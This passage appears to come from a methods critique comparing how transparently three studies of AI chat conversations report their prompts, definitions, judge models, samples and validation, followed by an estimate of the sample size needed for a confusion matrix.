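|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Published | Published for the 15 facets they wrote, but not for the one that sorts requests into domains | In the AI Observatory's code, which they used unchanged |
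| Definitions | Published | Published, with examples | Taken from the AI Observatory |
| Judge version | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 for the small test, not stated for the full run | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Sample | Described | Described, but with the conflicting accounts of what Anthropic removed | Described, with counts at each stage |
| Confusion matrix | No, only agreement rates from 100 conversations | No, only a test on ten WildChat conversations per facet | No, but anyone can make one |
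| Conversations | Private | Private | Public |

The two studies of Claude do well on everything a company can publish without anyone reading private conversations. Shao and colleagues could easily add the judge's version, but only Anthropic could supply the confusion matrix, which wouldn't require a huge project. If authorised staff labelled a random 400 of the Stanford conversations that had a task, and found 56% of them consequential or high-stakes, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. That would be just enough to support "over half" for conversations with a task.
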